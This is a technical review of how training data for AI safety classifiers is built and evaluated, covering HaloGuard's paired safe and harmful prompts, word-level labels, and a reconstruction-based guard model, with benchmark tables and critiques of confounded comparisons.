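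WildGuardMix was not the best training set for every test. On ToxicChat's real user messages, the larger filter scored 61.7 after training on WildGuardMix and 70.0 after training on Aegis 2.0.

### Paired counterfactuals

Borderline prompts give a filter safe examples about alarming topics, but the safe and harmful examples may still differ in length, tone or vocabulary. Paired counterfactuals remove more of these differences by matching each harmful prompt with a safe one.

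Kaushik and colleagues (2020) developed the idea for general language tasks by editing texts to reverse the label while leaving most of the wording alone. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions, and vice versa. Edited texts therefore have biases of their own, and developers should train on both versions, not on the edited texts alone.

HaloGuard applies the idea to safety on a large scale. It divides harmful requests into narrow subcategories and requires a safe counterpart for each. For arson, it lists terms such as "accelerant" and legitimate subjects that share them, such as fire investigation. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and its safe counterpart together, both in the style of a real prompt. If "accelerant" appears in both, the filter can't use that word to distinguish the harmful prompt from the safe one.

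The complete dataset has 1,259,451 prompts in 47 languages, counting English:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Borderline safe | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary safe | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The developers drew it from a pool that contained 155,769 safe twins. They kept each pair, with all its translations and altered copies, together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the filter could have been trained on a harmful prompt and tested on its safe twin.

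A filter trained only on harmful and borderline prompts might learn to treat unusual formatting or an aggressive tone as dangerous, even in a message about daily life. Ordinary safe prompts about programming, creative writing and other everyday subjects are meant to prevent this.

### What HaloGuard's scores can establish

HaloGuard's developers compare the finished filter with other companies' filters but not with a version of HaloGuard trained without the pairs, so their results can't show how much the pairing contributed. HaloGuard also has a newer base model than many of those filters and a very large training set, and either could also affect the comparison.

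Some of the benchmarks also share sources with the filter's training data. The developers took style examples and difficult prompts from the training parts of several public datasets, and four of the seven benchmarks come from those datasets. The table gives F1, with the best result for another filter in the last column.

| Benchmark | Source also used for training | HaloGuard, 0.8B | HaloGuard, 4B | Best other filter |
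|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Yes | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | Yes | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| WildGuardTest | Yes | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | No | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HarmBench | No | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100 |

HaloGuard leads on three of the four familiar sources. Of the unfamiliar ones, it leads only on OpenAI's moderation set, by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. The other two unfamiliar sources leave almost no room for improvement. The comparison leaves out Qwen3Guard's loose verdicts, against which HaloGuard's lead on ToxicChat is much smaller.

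The score of 96 on WildGuardTest is surprisingly high, given that its annotators often disagreed about what was harmful. HaloGuard's developers used 49,550 examples from WildGuard's data, so the filter may have learned to match some of that dataset's labelling patterns as well as to detect harm better.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports two false-positive rates for its larger model, 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in the main results. The smaller model's rate is 4.3%, so it is unclear which model raises fewer false alarms.

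A proper test of the pairing would involve replacing the twins with the same number of unpaired borderline prompts on the same subjects and retraining the filter. This would separate the effect of close matching from the effect of having many borderline prompts.

### Data generated from a written policy

HaloGuard's developers generated their pairs from the company's constitution, a written policy. Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using a similar policy to generate training data for filters on both prompts and answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes Anthropic's safe examples as one general pool, whereas HaloGuard's developers wrote separate safe examples for each harmful subject.

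HaloGuard's constitution has 29 harmful policies and 17 areas of ordinary safe use, which its developers divided into 2,940 subcategories. With a policy this detailed, developers can count the examples in each subcategory and generate more where there are too few. They can also change the policy without searching for new human-written prompts, though they still have to retrain the filter on the new data.

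It is less clear that a filter needs so many subcategories. Islam and Surdeanu removed four kinds of harm from WildGuardMix's training data and retrained their 86-million-parameter filter. These are its F1 scores on test prompts of each kind:

| Kind of harm | Included in training | Removed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
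| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100 |

The filter recognised three of the four kinds of harmful request almost as well without labelled examples of them as with them. Copyright was the exception, perhaps because a request to copy a book resembles other harmful requests less than a threat or a fraud does. Detailed coverage may matter most for subjects like copyright. The experiment used only four broad categories, so it can't show how many finer divisions would help.

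### Regularities in generated data

A language model can balance a dataset's topics and still leave clues to the labels. HaloGuard's safe twins use nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and clinical practice. If harmful prompts rarely mention a statute or a newspaper article, the filter could learn to treat such mentions as signs of safety. To partly guard against this, the developers give some harmful prompts an educational or professional pretext and add the same kinds of wrapper to safe prompts. They report no test of whether the remaining differences affect the filter.

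Generated prompts also tend to be cleaner and longer than real ones. The developers found that a model usually wrote prompts about one length category longer than requested, so they asked for shorter ones. They also rewrote some prompts to sound more natural. These corrections help only if they affect harmful and safe prompts alike.

The training data for an early version of HaloGuard included translations of the harmful prompts but not of the safe ones, so the filter learned to treat language as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-certainty. Translating both the harmful and the safe prompt in each pair was meant to fix this.

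The final data are still uneven, even though the developers describe each language as roughly balanced. Harmful prompts make up 45.4% of the English data but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data. For the simple classifier in the "write" example, switching from English to one of those three languages would change the log-odds of harm by

ln(0.254 / 0.746) − ln(0.454 / 0.546) = −0.89

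This is about half the effect of "write", in the opposite direction. A filter that learned it would be more likely to miss harmful prompts in those languages.

Some of the imbalance comes from the translating models, which refused to translate 5% to 20% of harmful prompts in a typical language. Their refusals can also end up in the data as prompts. In one case, a model refused in Swahili, and a checker that looked for English refusals let the text through with a harmless label. The developers now compare the meaning of each translation with that of known refusals.

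Automated checks make mistakes too. In a trial with Amharic, a checking model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched that check off for several African languages, which avoids losing good examples but lets more bad ones through. Generating prompts saves the work of writing them by hand, but someone still has to write the policy, inspect samples and investigate failures like this one.

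### Labels for individual words

The remedies so far change which prompts a filter trains on. Islam and Surdeanu instead kept the prompts and labeled the words that justify each verdict. Their filter learns to classify the whole prompt and each of its words at the same time.

GPT-4o-mini produced the word labels. It was asked why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, whatever the correct label was. If it gave the correct verdict both times, despite one misleading question, the words that appeared in both explanations became the prompt's word labels. Otherwise, the prompt received none. This process labelled words in 66% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, 67% in WildGuardMix and 86% in ToxicChat.

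The matched comparison uses the same network trained without word labels. These are average F1 scores after training on each of the three datasets in turn:

| Filter | Test prompts from the same dataset | Test prompts from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 86M, prompt labels only | 83.7 | 68.2 |
| 86M, prompt and word labels | 80.7 | 71.0 |
| 304M, prompt labels only | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| 304M, prompt and word labels | 84.6 | 73.0 |

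Both filter sizes gained nearly three points on unfamiliar datasets. Scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but several gains were no larger than the variation between training runs. The largest gain was the smaller filter's improvement from 57.1 to 67.6 when trained on Aegis 2.0 and tested on ToxicChat.

The smaller filter's lower average on familiar datasets comes mostly from ToxicChat, where it caught 90% of unsafe prompts but only 54% of its flags were correct. Tuning its threshold on separate prompts raised its F1 on ToxicChat from 67 to 75, just below the 77 of the filter without word labels. The word labels may therefore have shifted the filter towards false alarms more than they weakened its ability to tell safe prompts from harmful ones.

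The comparison does not isolate the word labels completely, because the new filter also has a different loss. That loss increases the penalty for a mistake on a word when the word has its usual label. Suppose "kill" has an unsafe label in 90 training contexts and a safe label in 10. The strength of the adjustment is

|90 − 10| / (90 + 10) = 0.8

so a confident mistake on an unsafe use of "kill" costs up to 1.8 times the normal amount. For "kill a computer process", where the label goes against the usual pattern, the adjustment is zero.

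The adjusted loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy in 17 of 24 comparisons on unfamiliar datasets, counting both the verdicts on prompts and the labels on words, even though the adjustment might be expected to strengthen the link between "kill" and danger. With word labels and the ordinary loss, the smaller filter averaged about 2.5 points higher on these datasets than the version without word labels, while the larger filter averaged only 0.9 points higher. Those figures appear to come from single runs, so they are rough estimates of how much the word labels contributed.

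The labels are also of limited quality. One person marked unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini ranged from κ = 0.44 to 0.55. Many disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". A filter trained on the shorter version could learn to rely on the word without its context.

Islam and Surdeanu checked that the filter used the words it highlighted by hiding the three most suspicious ones, which reduced the smaller filter's F1 on Aegis 2.0 from 86.5 to 40.4. The drop shows that the highlighted words affected the verdict, but not that the filter had learned to interpret them properly. Removing "explosives" from a request may make it harmless, so a filter that interpreted the request properly could change its verdict, but so would one that only recognised keywords.

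### Learning from every word without new labels

*Safety Reconstructed* describes a way to use more of each prompt without labelling its words. Instead of predicting a one-word verdict, LLaDA-Guard, the filter in the paper, learns to fill in hidden words of the prompt, once on the assumption that the prompt is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

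and a positive score means "unsafe". Because every word affects the score, the filter can't reach a low loss by attending only to the most suspicious phrase.

The researchers trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. It had the best average rank across seven unfamiliar benchmarks, and the researchers report that it wrongly flagged fewer safe prompts containing alarming words. Its probabilities were closer to the true frequencies, with an average calibration error of 0.09, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3Guard. But the other guard models have different base models and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the new method.

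The method doesn't remove a correlation from the data either. If "write" is six times as common in harmful training prompts as in safe ones, a model that learns those frequencies will give "write" a higher probability as the missing word when the prompt is assumed to be unsafe than when it is assumed to be safe. With no other context, the word would add ln 6, or 1.79, to the score. The rest of the prompt can outweigh it, but the developer still needs safe prompts that contain the word.
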